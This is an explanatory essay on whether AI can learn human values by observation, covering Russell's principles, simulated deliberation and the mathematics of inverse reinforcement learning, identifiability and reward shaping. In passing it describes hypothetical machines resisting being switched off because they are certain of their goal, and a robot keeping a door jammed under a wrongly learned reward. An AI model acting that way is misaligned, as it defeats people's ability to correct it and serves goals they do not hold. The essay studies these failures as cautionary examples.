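# Can an AI learn what is best for everyone by observing and simulating people instead of asking them?

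## What would an AI have to learn to act for everyone's good?

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. The system learns its goal from evidence about what people value, instead of having designers write the goal by hand. Almost anything can serve as evidence, from a spoken order to a shopping record. In the most ambitious version, a capable enough system would work out what is best for everyone by watching what people do, reading what they have written, and perhaps simulating them, without relying on orders or asking anyone questions.

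The approach exists because hand-written goals tend to go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. Listing more goals helps less than one might hope, because people leave out most of what they care about. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that anyone on the street, if asked what a self-driving car should do, would say "collision avoidance". But a very safe car drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often been stuck in San Francisco traffic behind a car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag.

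### The case for inferring instead of asking

Designers could respond by asking more people more questions. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, took as a benchmark the mini-public, a small random group of citizens who study a question, debate it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. A chatbot faces millions of questions that depend on values, such as whether to refuse a particular joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion. Even at $100,000 each, a million mini-publics would cost $100 billion.

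Value surveys need so much human moderation that they do not scale well, according to Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Online platforms where people vote on short statements do scale, but they can miss the reasoning behind the votes, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out. Both methods also assume that people's answers are reliable, though survey answers are notoriously sensitive to wording.

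People reveal what they value through what they do and write. They turn down a better-paid job to stay near their parents, or write a furious review of a hotel. Institutions also provide evidence, since inheritance laws and hospitals' rules for whom to treat first came out of long arguments about who should get what. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out the best-known version of learning values from behaviour in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he observed that humans recognise purposes in behaviour without effort. Someone who sees a person press buttons on a cash machine and take the money understands that the person is making a withdrawal. If the person steps back and repeats this, the observer starts to wonder, and on spotting a camera crew concludes that the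 person is an actor in a film. Russell thinks that machines could make similar inferences. They would get a "general prior about human preferences", a starting set of probabilities, from books and novels, then refine it for each individual, on learning for instance that this one is a vegan and voted for Trump.

There are reasons beyond convenience to learn what is good for people by observing them instead of asking. A close friend can choose a good present without a questionnaire. Infants and people with advanced dementia can't fill in a survey, but we still think we can know what is good for them. Choices are also informative because people give something up to make them, which they usually don't do when answering a question. A system with access to most of what humanity has written, and to the choices of billions of living people, would have far more evidence than the friend. If it could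 infer people's values better than they can state them, asking them would mostly add delay and error.

AI companies already want a weaker version of this, in which inference fills gaps in a model's instructions instead of replacing them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new guidance covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer.

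### Russell's three principles

Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the core of his book. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can. It is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour". Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, however far in the future, from a taste for olives to a wish that one's grandchildren live in a democracy.

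The uncertainty does most of the work for safety. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A machine that is unsure can treat the attempt as information. Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a robot, Robbie, that could book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie checks with her first, she will refuse whenever the true value is negative, and the losses turn into zeros. Suppose every value in the range is equally likely. Then she accepts 60% of the time, at an average value of +30, and the expected payoff is 0.6 × 30 = 18 instead of 10. Russell and his collaborators proved a general version: unless the robot is completely certain what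 the human would decide, it does better to let her decide. (This assumes that Harriet knows what she wants.)

But Robbie gains those 8 points by asking. Russell's third principle allows a machine to learn from speech, since speech is a kind of behaviour. Petersen (2020) says in *Machines learning values* that a machine trying to find out what humans would find rewarding should consider their coaching and self-reports along with their other behaviour, giving what they report some weight but being ready to override it. A proposal to manage without asking therefore goes further than Russell does, because it still relies on human behaviour but excludes what people tell the machine.

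Russell also does not expect the learning to finish. He discussed this in an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview (2026), he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

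### Policies and reward functions

Quanta Magazine reports that Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin had a two-armed robot watch a person set a table. When the person put a fork to the left of a plate, the robot could not tell at first whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. Niekum's algorithms let it learn the pattern after a few demonstrations.

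A policy is a rule saying which action an agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation. "Wherever there is a plate, put a fork on its left" is a policy. A reward function scores situations and actions by how much an agent wants them: a table at which every guest can eat comfortably scores high, a heap of forks scores low, and a broken plate costs a good deal. In symbols, a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and a reward function R(s, a) gives a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designers supply R, and the machine searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

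R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.

Copying the policy can get the table set, but a copied policy gives no guidance beyond the situations it covers. If the household runs out of forks or invites a left-handed guest, a robot that has learned only "fork on the left" has no way to adapt, while one that has learned to value the guests' comfort can work out something new. A system that acts for everyone will constantly meet situations that nobody has demonstrated, so it needs something like the reward function. But the robot's observations don't determine the reward function, because forks on the left would fit a household that cares about comfort or one that cares only about how the table looks.

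### From an instruction to a simulated answer

"Without asking" is vague, because evidence about what people want can be more or less direct. The same household could supply all of the following kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | At the dinner table | Does the person give it to tell the system what they want? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Forks on the left, please" | Yes |
| Vote | The family votes on a rule for the robot | Yes |
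| Rating | A guest gives tonight's table four stars | Yes |
| Purchase | Someone buys a second set of forks | Rarely |
| Click | Someone opens a recipe for soup | Rarely |
| Diary | Someone writes that dinner was a disaster | No |
| Simulated answer | A language model predicts what Grandmother would say | No, she gives nothing |

Direct input is anything a person gives in order to tell the system what they want, such as a rating. Everything else, such as a purchase, is indirect evidence. The distinction depends on purpose, so the same act can be either. A click on a "show me less of this" button is direct input. A ballot in a general election is indirect evidence if an AI system analyses the results years later, but a ballot on the system's own rules is direct input. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a similar case, in which members of the public settled principles for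 a model through online deliberation and the company then trained a new model to follow them. Some cases are borderline, such as a shopper who skips a product so that the shop's algorithm will stop recommending it. Direct input is not always more informative, since a diary may reveal more about a person's values than a year of star ratings.

Most simulations of people still depend on asking, because they consist largely of answers that somebody once gave. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had people write down opinions and rate statements in order to train a model to predict individuals' preferences. In Leike's plan, designers hire participants from varied backgrounds, each of whom might write a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views. The designers then record the participants deliberating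 on questions of value. A language model learns to imitate each participant from their written background, and copies of the model, each given a different background, debate new questions.

Leike considers three ways to check such a model. One is a standard measure of how well it predicts the recorded words, which Leike thinks is uninformative. The other two rely on people again. Participants score how well the model represents them, or a real mini-public decides the same question for comparison. Leike also wants humans to take part in every important decision, and offers the simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest. In practice, such a system asks a few people and reuses their answers for many others.

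### Four steps from watching to everyone's good

Even with all the indirect evidence it could use, a system would have to complete four steps, and the table-setting robot has barely begun the first.

An AI would have to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but people also act from habit, by mistake, in a bad mood, or because they had no better option. Russell told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is "so far from being rational" that it could be very hard for machines to reconstruct what people really want. He added that people's preferences change, both over a lifetime and from hour to hour.

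An AI would have to learn about people it cannot observe from people it can. Someone who pays in cash and never posts online leaves little data, and people not yet born leave none. The AI can only fill these gaps by inferring from similar people. Leike suggests that a simulated mini-public could include a trans man of Asian descent, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes Greg Egan's novels, whether or not such a person exists. Leike sees this inclusiveness as an advantage. But Leike also wants designers to keep checking simulations against real people, which they can do only if a real person with that background could take part in a deliberation.

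What people prefer can also differ from their welfare, meaning what is good for them. A mountaineer may badly want to finish an expedition that is miserable from start to finish. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell had the idea in 2014 that the purpose of AI had to do with "the aggregate quality of human experience", but the principles he later published are about preferences. Gabriel distinguishes further between AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, is one attempt to reconcile preferences with welfare.

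Last, the system needs a rule for trading off people's interests, because what is good for one person is often bad for another. Russell's essay lists several parts of this problem as unsolved, including how to treat the preferences of evil people, how to treat goods that people want because others lack them, and how to judge whether something matters more to one person than something else does to another. Most alignment research has avoided the issue by treating preferences as monolithic, according to Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*. Leike expects the choice of rule to matter a great deal. A simple majority vote tends to override minorities with strong views, while quadratic voting lets people put more weight on what they care about most, with each extra vote on a question using up more of a voter's credits than the last. The same simulated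 debate could therefore lead to different decisions depending on the voting rule.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a different division of the work, a framework by Liscio and colleagues with three stages: identify which values matter in a setting, estimate how each person ranks them, and aggregate the results. The framework has no separate stage for learning about people nobody has observed, or for accounting for the difference between what people value and what benefits them.

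### Why one good step does not repair a bad one

Each step works on the output of the step before, so errors travel. Suppose a system estimates how much each of *n* people values late-night snack deliveries, and that its estimate for person *i* is

uᵢ + b + eᵢ

where uᵢ is the true value, eᵢ is an error peculiar to that person, and b is an error that the system makes about everyone, perhaps because it mistakes tiredness for appetite. If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging over more people makes them wash out. It does nothing to b. A billion customers would yield an extremely precise estimate of the wrong number, and a perfectly fair rule for combining preferences would then distribute snacks on the strength of it.

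Completing an early step does not complete the later ones either. A perfect model of everyone who shops online does not correct for the people who don't. Knowing everything a smoker wants does not show whether having the cigarettes would be good for them. The system also needs a way to decide whether two flatmates' mild enjoyment of loud music outweighs a third's strong aversion to it, even if it knows all three preferences for certain.

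Errors sometimes cancel by luck, though, and a later step can catch an earlier mistake if it uses new evidence. For example, a system that consults medical records when it turns preferences into welfare might discover that its figure for snacks is too high. Without the records, it would have missed the problem even if it had combined the same faulty estimates more cleverly.

Gabriel concludes that inference from human data cannot solve the alignment problem by itself. More evidence can show what people do and believe, but what a machine ought to do is a question of value, and people's existing choices could be mistaken. Somebody must also decide whose behaviour the machine learns from, and whether to include sociopaths. A defender of inference can accept this and reply that designers need to make only a few such decisions, after which the machine can learn the rest. That reply becomes weaker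 the more decisions designers have to make, and decisions about whose preferences count, and for how much, are among the most contested.

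## How does a machine infer what people want from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a precise description of a person's situation, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor *γ*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there.

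Suppose a writer spends every hour either on the sofa or at the desk. These are the two states, and the two actions are choosing the sofa or the desk for the next hour. An hour at the desk is worth 1 to the writer, an hour on the sofa is worth 0, and γ is 0.9.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

In the forward problem, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine works out what each state is worth, counting the future as well as the present:

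V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where *a* is the best action and the sum runs over all the states it could lead to. If the writer always chooses the desk, starting at the desk is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and starting on the sofa is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since 10 is more than 9, the desk is the better place to spend the next hour, wherever the writer is now. That is the optimal policy.

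In the inverse problem, the machine sees the writer choose the desk every time, and has to find the rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition as follows. Write the rewards of all the states as a list r, and their values as a list v. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities for the action the person takes, and Pₐ the same table for some other action *a*. The values then satisfy v = r + γP*v, which rearranges to v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The person's action is the best one if, from every state, it leads to a future worth at least as much as any other action would, so P*v ≥ Pₐv. Substituting for v gives

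(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action *a*.

In the writer's case, the algebra reduces to R(desk) ≥ R(sofa). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 1,000 and 0, or −5 and −6 if the writer hates both.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality. If r = 0, the left-hand side is 0 whatever the person did, and 0 ≥ 0. But, as *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, a zero reward makes every other policy optimal as well. Someone who cares about nothing might sit at a desk all day or do anything else. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

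Ng and Russell therefore favoured candidate rewards that make the observed action beat the runner-up by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. They also capped the size of the rewards, since otherwise the margin could grow without limit. Zhu and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent in a grid of 16 × 16 squares. The recovered rewards led to the right action in 94% of squares. Their cosine similarity with the true rewards was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and random rewards would score around 0. But the algorithm was given the agent's choice in every square, and the agent never chose badly.

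The criteria also settle details that the behaviour leaves open. Unless the penalty on non-zero rewards is large, they give the writer's desk the highest reward allowed and the sofa the lowest, whether the writer loves the desk or barely prefers it. They also fail when the writer sometimes chooses the sofa, because treating both choices as optimal forces the two rewards to be equal. Zhu and colleagues warn that the method will probably return zero rewards everywhere when someone alternates between conflicting subgoals.

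### Matching results without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the true reward. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designers have listed:

R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

For a car journey, the features might be miles of motorway and left turns. Suppose an expert driver averages six miles of motorway and two left turns per trip. A learner with the same averages earns the same average reward as the expert whatever the weights are, because that reward is just each average multiplied by its weight and added up. So the learner can do as well as the expert without knowing whether the expert hates left turns or doesn't mind them. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance after a few iterations, even though it may never recover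 the expert's reward function.

Like a copied policy, though, matching the averages is little help if a new road opens, because the machine would then need the weights themselves. It also doesn't fully determine the behaviour, since a driver could average two left turns per trip by making two on every trip, or four on every other trip and none on the rest.

### A model with room for mistakes

Most later methods drop the assumption that people always choose the best option. They assume Boltzmann rationality instead, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

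P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

with the sum running over all the available options *b*. The rationality parameter β says how consistently the person picks what they value more. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, β = 0 gives completely random choices, and the choices approach perfection as β goes to infinity.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the Boltzmann model to work by Luce in 1959. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the model's exponential form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some distance of the best available, the Boltzmann formula is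 the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification: investigating which option is best takes energy, so people stop before they are certain.

Suppose that a commuter takes route A on 73 days out of 100 and route B on the other 27. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives

73/27 = exp(β(V(A) − V(B)))

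so β × (V(A) − V(B)) = ln(73/27), which is about 1. If β is 1, route A is worth 1 more to her than route B. If β is 2, it is worth only 0.5 more. The data determine only the product. A commuter who cares a lot about the route but is half asleep in the mornings looks just like one who cares less and pays attention. More days of the same kind would not help, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a "calibration reward", meaning some choice for which the researchers already know what the options are worth. Most researchers just fix β, which amounts to choosing the unit in which they measure value.

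### What a toll reveals

The unit matters less when the goal is to learn how people trade one thing off against another. Suppose the only difference between the routes is that A is ten minutes faster. The value of ten minutes, multiplied by β, is then about 1. Now the city introduces a $2 toll on route A, and the commuter takes it on only 50 days in 100. An even split means that the two routes are worth the same to her, so she must value ten minutes at $2, or $12 an hour.

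This rate is the same whatever β is, because β multiplies the value of both the dollars and the minutes. The machine can also use the rate to make a testable prediction. With a toll of $4, the product of β and the value difference would be about −1, so she should take route A on about 27 days in 100.

The calculation works only because the toll changed. If she had faced a $2 toll from the beginning, the machine would have had one equation and two unknowns. It also needs the right list of features. If route A passes a good bakery, the machine will credit the ten minutes with some of the appeal of the bread. Roadworks that cut the time saving to five minutes would help to separate the two. (Whether unlimited data would separate everything is another matter.)

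### Bayesian IRL

Instead of picking a single reward function, Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it after every choice:

P(R | choice) ∝ P(choice | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is the probability of the reward function before the choice, and P(choice | R) comes from the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the machine starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the commuter: route A is worth 1 more to her than B, or B is worth 1 more than A. With β = 1, she would take A 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. After she takes A once, the machine assigns a 73% probability to her preferring it. That probability rises to 88% after she takes A two days in a row, and to 95% after three.

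The Boltzmann model also solves the problem of the zero reward. A commuter who cares about nothing would split her days evenly, so 73 days out of 100 is nearly 60,000 times less likely under a reward of zero than under a difference of 1. Ng and Russell's condition could not rule out zero because it required only that the observed behaviour be among the best available. The Boltzmann model also predicts how often people choose each option, and with a reward of zero those predictions are wrong. Jeon and colleagues show that as β goes to infinity, the probabilities reduce to Ng and Russell's requirement that the chosen option be at least as good as all the others.

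Assuming too high a β is dangerous. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that, when a person makes a bad choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the machine in the example assumed β = 5 and first observed the commuter on one of the 27 days she took route B, it would assign a 99.3% probability to her preferring B. With β = 1, it would assign only 73%, and further observations would soon correct the error.

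The machine also needs to know what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options that is often implicit. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Since nobody lists the options, the machine may get them wrong. If the commuter doesn't know that route B exists, the machine can't tell from her regular use of A whether she would prefer B.

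### Maximum entropy IRL

A model that treats each of a driver's turnings as a separate choice can predict different amounts of traffic on equally good routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three equally good paths between two places. One branches off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and split later. If the driver chooses at random between equally good turnings, the path that branches off early is taken 50% of the time and the others 25% each. On the way back the proportions can be different, even though the driver's preferences haven't changed.

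Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole paths instead. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model match the average features of the observed trips. Among all the distributions that do so, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. That way the model expresses no preference among paths beyond what the features require. The result has the same form as the Boltzmann formula:

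P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) lists the path's total features, θ · f(path) is its total reward, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate β, because the size of the weights does its job. The three equally good paths now get a third each.

To find the weights, the machine starts with a guess and computes the trips drivers would take if that guess were right. If real drivers use more motorway than predicted, the machine raises the weight on motorway, and if they make fewer left turns, it lowers the weight on left turns. It stops when the predicted and observed averages agree.

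Ziebart and colleagues inferred the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features such as speed, number of lanes and type of turn. The model learned how much weight to give each feature from a fifth of the usable trips and was tested on the remaining 7,403. Given where a trip began and ended, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.38% for the predicted fastest route and 77.30% for a model that treated each junction separately.

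So assuming that taxi drivers are in a hurry already accounts for most of the model's accuracy, and learning their preferences adds about six percentage points. The learned weights also let Ziebart and colleagues express drivers' aversion to each kind of turn and road in seconds, just as the toll allowed a conversion between dollars and minutes. Drivers treated every additional road segment, apart from its length, as equivalent to 1.4 more seconds of driving. The researchers learned this without asking the drivers anything, and Google Maps later used IRL on a far larger scale. But the taxi model learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers together, so it could not show whether some of them minded left turns more than others.

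### Learning from a vase

A machine may be able to learn what someone wants without seeing them do anything. If shoes are lined up neatly by the front door, somebody probably put them that way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, a woman called Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door, but forgets to mention the vase in the way. Although the robot has never seen Alice move, it can infer that she probably wants the vase intact, because she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it.

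The robot considers what Alice might want, and for each possibility works out how likely the room would be to end up as it is:

P(room now | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of past events that could have left the room as it is now. Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of their trips across the room. The vase would then survive ten trips only once in 1,024 cases. If Alice is careful, it would nearly always survive, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she wants it intact. By contrast, walking on the carpet leaves no trace, so the room provides little evidence of how she feels about carpets.

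Shah and colleagues built small grid worlds to test this. In one, a toy train runs around a track. A robot that tried to keep everything unchanged immediately broke the train, since a broken train stays put. Their algorithm inferred no preference about where the train was, but did infer that Alice would not want it broken. In another world, the robot had no task. It found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.

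The method depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. The longer she has been there, the more strongly an unbroken vase suggests that she was avoiding it. But if she has collected only two apples in a hundred time steps, she probably isn't very interested in apples. Alice must also have had a chance to break the vase. When it stood far from any route she would have taken, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered some routes that would have taken her past the vase.

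These grid worlds are tiny, and the designers told the robot which features might matter and how the world works. In a larger world, the robot could not consider every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains neural networks to simulate events backwards. The algorithm starts from the present state and simulates what the person might have done to reach it. It then returns to the beginning of that simulated past and simulates forwards what someone with the currently estimated reward function would do. If the vase stays unbroken in the backward simulations but breaks in the forward ones, the algorithm raises its estimate of how much the person minds broken vases. It repeats this process until the backward and forward simulations match.

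Lindner and colleagues gave the algorithm a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speed of its joints. The algorithm learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell on its back. Learning to jump took 50 snapshots. On simpler tasks, the algorithm could do worse than a crude method that only rewards looking like the snapshot. When the goal was to run backwards, the algorithm scored 5,730 from one snapshot, while the crude method scored 12,443.

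The state of the world can mislead as well. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A robot could easily conclude that he likes it that way. Shah and colleagues give the opposite case, where people want something they didn't bring about. Everyone wants the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so despite human activity, so their algorithm would miss the preference. Both algorithms also assume that one person produced the observed state, but in most rooms that matter, such as offices and hospital wards, it results from many people interfering with what others do.

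### Several people with different values

If the machine can tell people apart, it can learn how much weight each person gives to different values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in two stages. First, the machine learns a separate reward function for each value, which represents what that value means in a given setting. Then it observes each agent and uses a version of maximum entropy IRL to work out how much weight that agent gives to each value.

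They illustrate this with two routes. The one through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route is worth 2 × −1.8 − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × −2.1 − 1.2 = −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. Someone who saw only this choice might think the driver cared more about sustainability than efficiency, but the driver chose the motorway because it is only a little slower and much better on fuel.

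In one experiment, simulated firefighters weighed professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against saving as many lives as possible. The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002 and correctly predicted which of two courses of action they would prefer more than 99% of the time. In the other, simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method correctly predicted their preferences at least 95% of the time.

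These results are good, but the conditions were very favourable. The simulated agents followed exactly the kind of formula the method is designed to find, and the researchers gave the algorithm the agents' complete policies instead of a sample of trips. The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "sustainability". It learns that meaning from experts who say how much better one course of action is than another, so it does involve asking people, though about what a value means, not what they want. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tried it on real people making sequences of decisions.

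Even so, the algorithm could not always recover the Shanghai drivers' values from their routes. Faster roads there also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to arrive early and one who wants to protect the environment often take the same route. One simulated driver gave a weight of 0.67 to efficiency, 0.33 to comfort and nothing to sustainability. The algorithm reproduced this driver's routes perfectly but estimated the weights as 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, wrongly inferring some concern for the environment.

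## Would enough observation settle what a person wants?

The algorithm seems to have got the Shanghai driver's values wrong only because it lacked evidence, which it could get by observing the driver in a city where the faster roads don't also save fuel. We might hope that, in general, an AI that watches more people in more situations will get closer to the truth about what they want, or at least close enough to act on.

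Enough observation settles what a person does. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), an observer can estimate a person's policy by counting how often they take each action in each situation, and the estimate becomes exact as the data grow without limit. But the policy may still not determine the reward function, which represents what the person wants, for two reasons. The first is that several reward functions can lead the same decision-maker to the same behaviour, a problem that varied evidence can largely solve. The second is that the machine may not know how the person's wants lead to their actions, and more evidence doesn't solve that.

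### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some differences between reward functions are harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that changing the units of all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the choices of an agent that always takes the best option.

Potential-based shaping changes the rewards more drastically. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and add the following to the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

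Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

The person gains Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁), then γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person started. Every course of action therefore gains the same amount, so the behaviour stays the same.

Take the writer from the previous section, for whom an hour at the desk is worth 1, an hour on the sofa is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Setting Φ to −10 for the desk and 0 for the sofa gives these rewards:

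| Where the writer is, and what they choose | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the desk, stays there | 1 | 0 |
| At the desk, moves to the sofa | 1 | −9 |
| On the sofa, moves to the desk | 0 | 9 |
| On the sofa, stays there | 0 | 0 |

The shaped rewards describe someone who gets nothing from working but loves sitting down to work. If the writer follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they will choose the desk 71% of the time under the rewards in either column.

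Now suppose the study door jams, so a writer who tries to reach the desk stays on the sofa. Each failed attempt is worth 9 under the shaped reward but nothing under the true reward, so a machine that had learned the shaped reward would try to keep the door jammed.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes a result that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the person follows the Boltzmann model, and γ, β and the effects of each action are known, then two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when some choice of Φ turns one into the other. Cao and colleagues use a count to show why the policy can't fully determine the reward function. The writer has two options in each of two states, so the reward function consists of four numbers. The policy supplies only two numbers: how often the writer chooses the desk from each place. That leaves two numbers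 free, one value of Φ for each state.

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices usually supply the missing fact themselves by fixing one action's reward in advance. In Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. Researchers could also rule out the shaped rewards by having the machine assume that the writer cares only about being at the desk or on the sofa, not about moving between them.

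Observation often doesn't need to settle what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine that only has to imitate someone can use the wrong reward function, as long as it helps with the imitation. The reward function has to be right if the machine's task is to find out what the person wants.

### Watching under different conditions

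Shaping leaves behavior unchanged because each gain comes with a matching loss one step later, and the match depends on γ and on what the actions do. If either changes, the true and shaped rewards can predict different behavior. Suppose a second writer has the same tastes but less patience, with γ = 0.5. The true reward predicts that this writer will choose the desk 62% of the time. The shaped reward predicts 99%, because leaving the desk subtracts 9 and coming back an hour later adds 9, which this writer counts as only 4.5.

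Cao and colleagues proved that two such agents are typically enough. If they share a reward function but discount the future differently, or if their actions have sufficiently different effects, the machine can recover the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the exception, which is that two environments are not enough if shaping the true reward differently in each can produce the same function.

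Amin and Singh went further and let the machine design the environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It might care only about *x*, or it might also like *y* a little. By moving the walls, the experimenter can learn that the agent prefers *y* once *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

An experimenter who could make any action lead to any state would need few experiments to learn how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each experiment, to find the best and worst states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble offers a 30% chance of the best, the state lies 30% of the way up the scale from worst to best. By halving the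 range of possible odds each time, the experimenter could place a thousand states to within a hundredth of the scale in fewer than 30 experiments. By contrast, when Amin and Singh tried methods that used a single maze of 100 squares, even the best method was off by more than 5 on some square, although the most valuable square was worth only 10.

Nobody can rearrange a human life like this, and Amin and Singh themselves call the assumption unrealistic. Three other results show how much the answer depends on the conditions.

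Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires knowing how patient they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested different pairs of discount factors, which measure patience, in a toy problem with only two experts. Each pair had a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of those reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

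The environments also have to differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a case with two experts whose actions had almost no influence on where they ended up. The formal condition for recovering the reward held, but the exact negative of the true reward fitted the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With a finite number of demonstrations, a machine could easily infer this reversed reward instead of the true one. In a third environment, where an agent could choose to stay in the better state, the machine would then mostly choose to leave.

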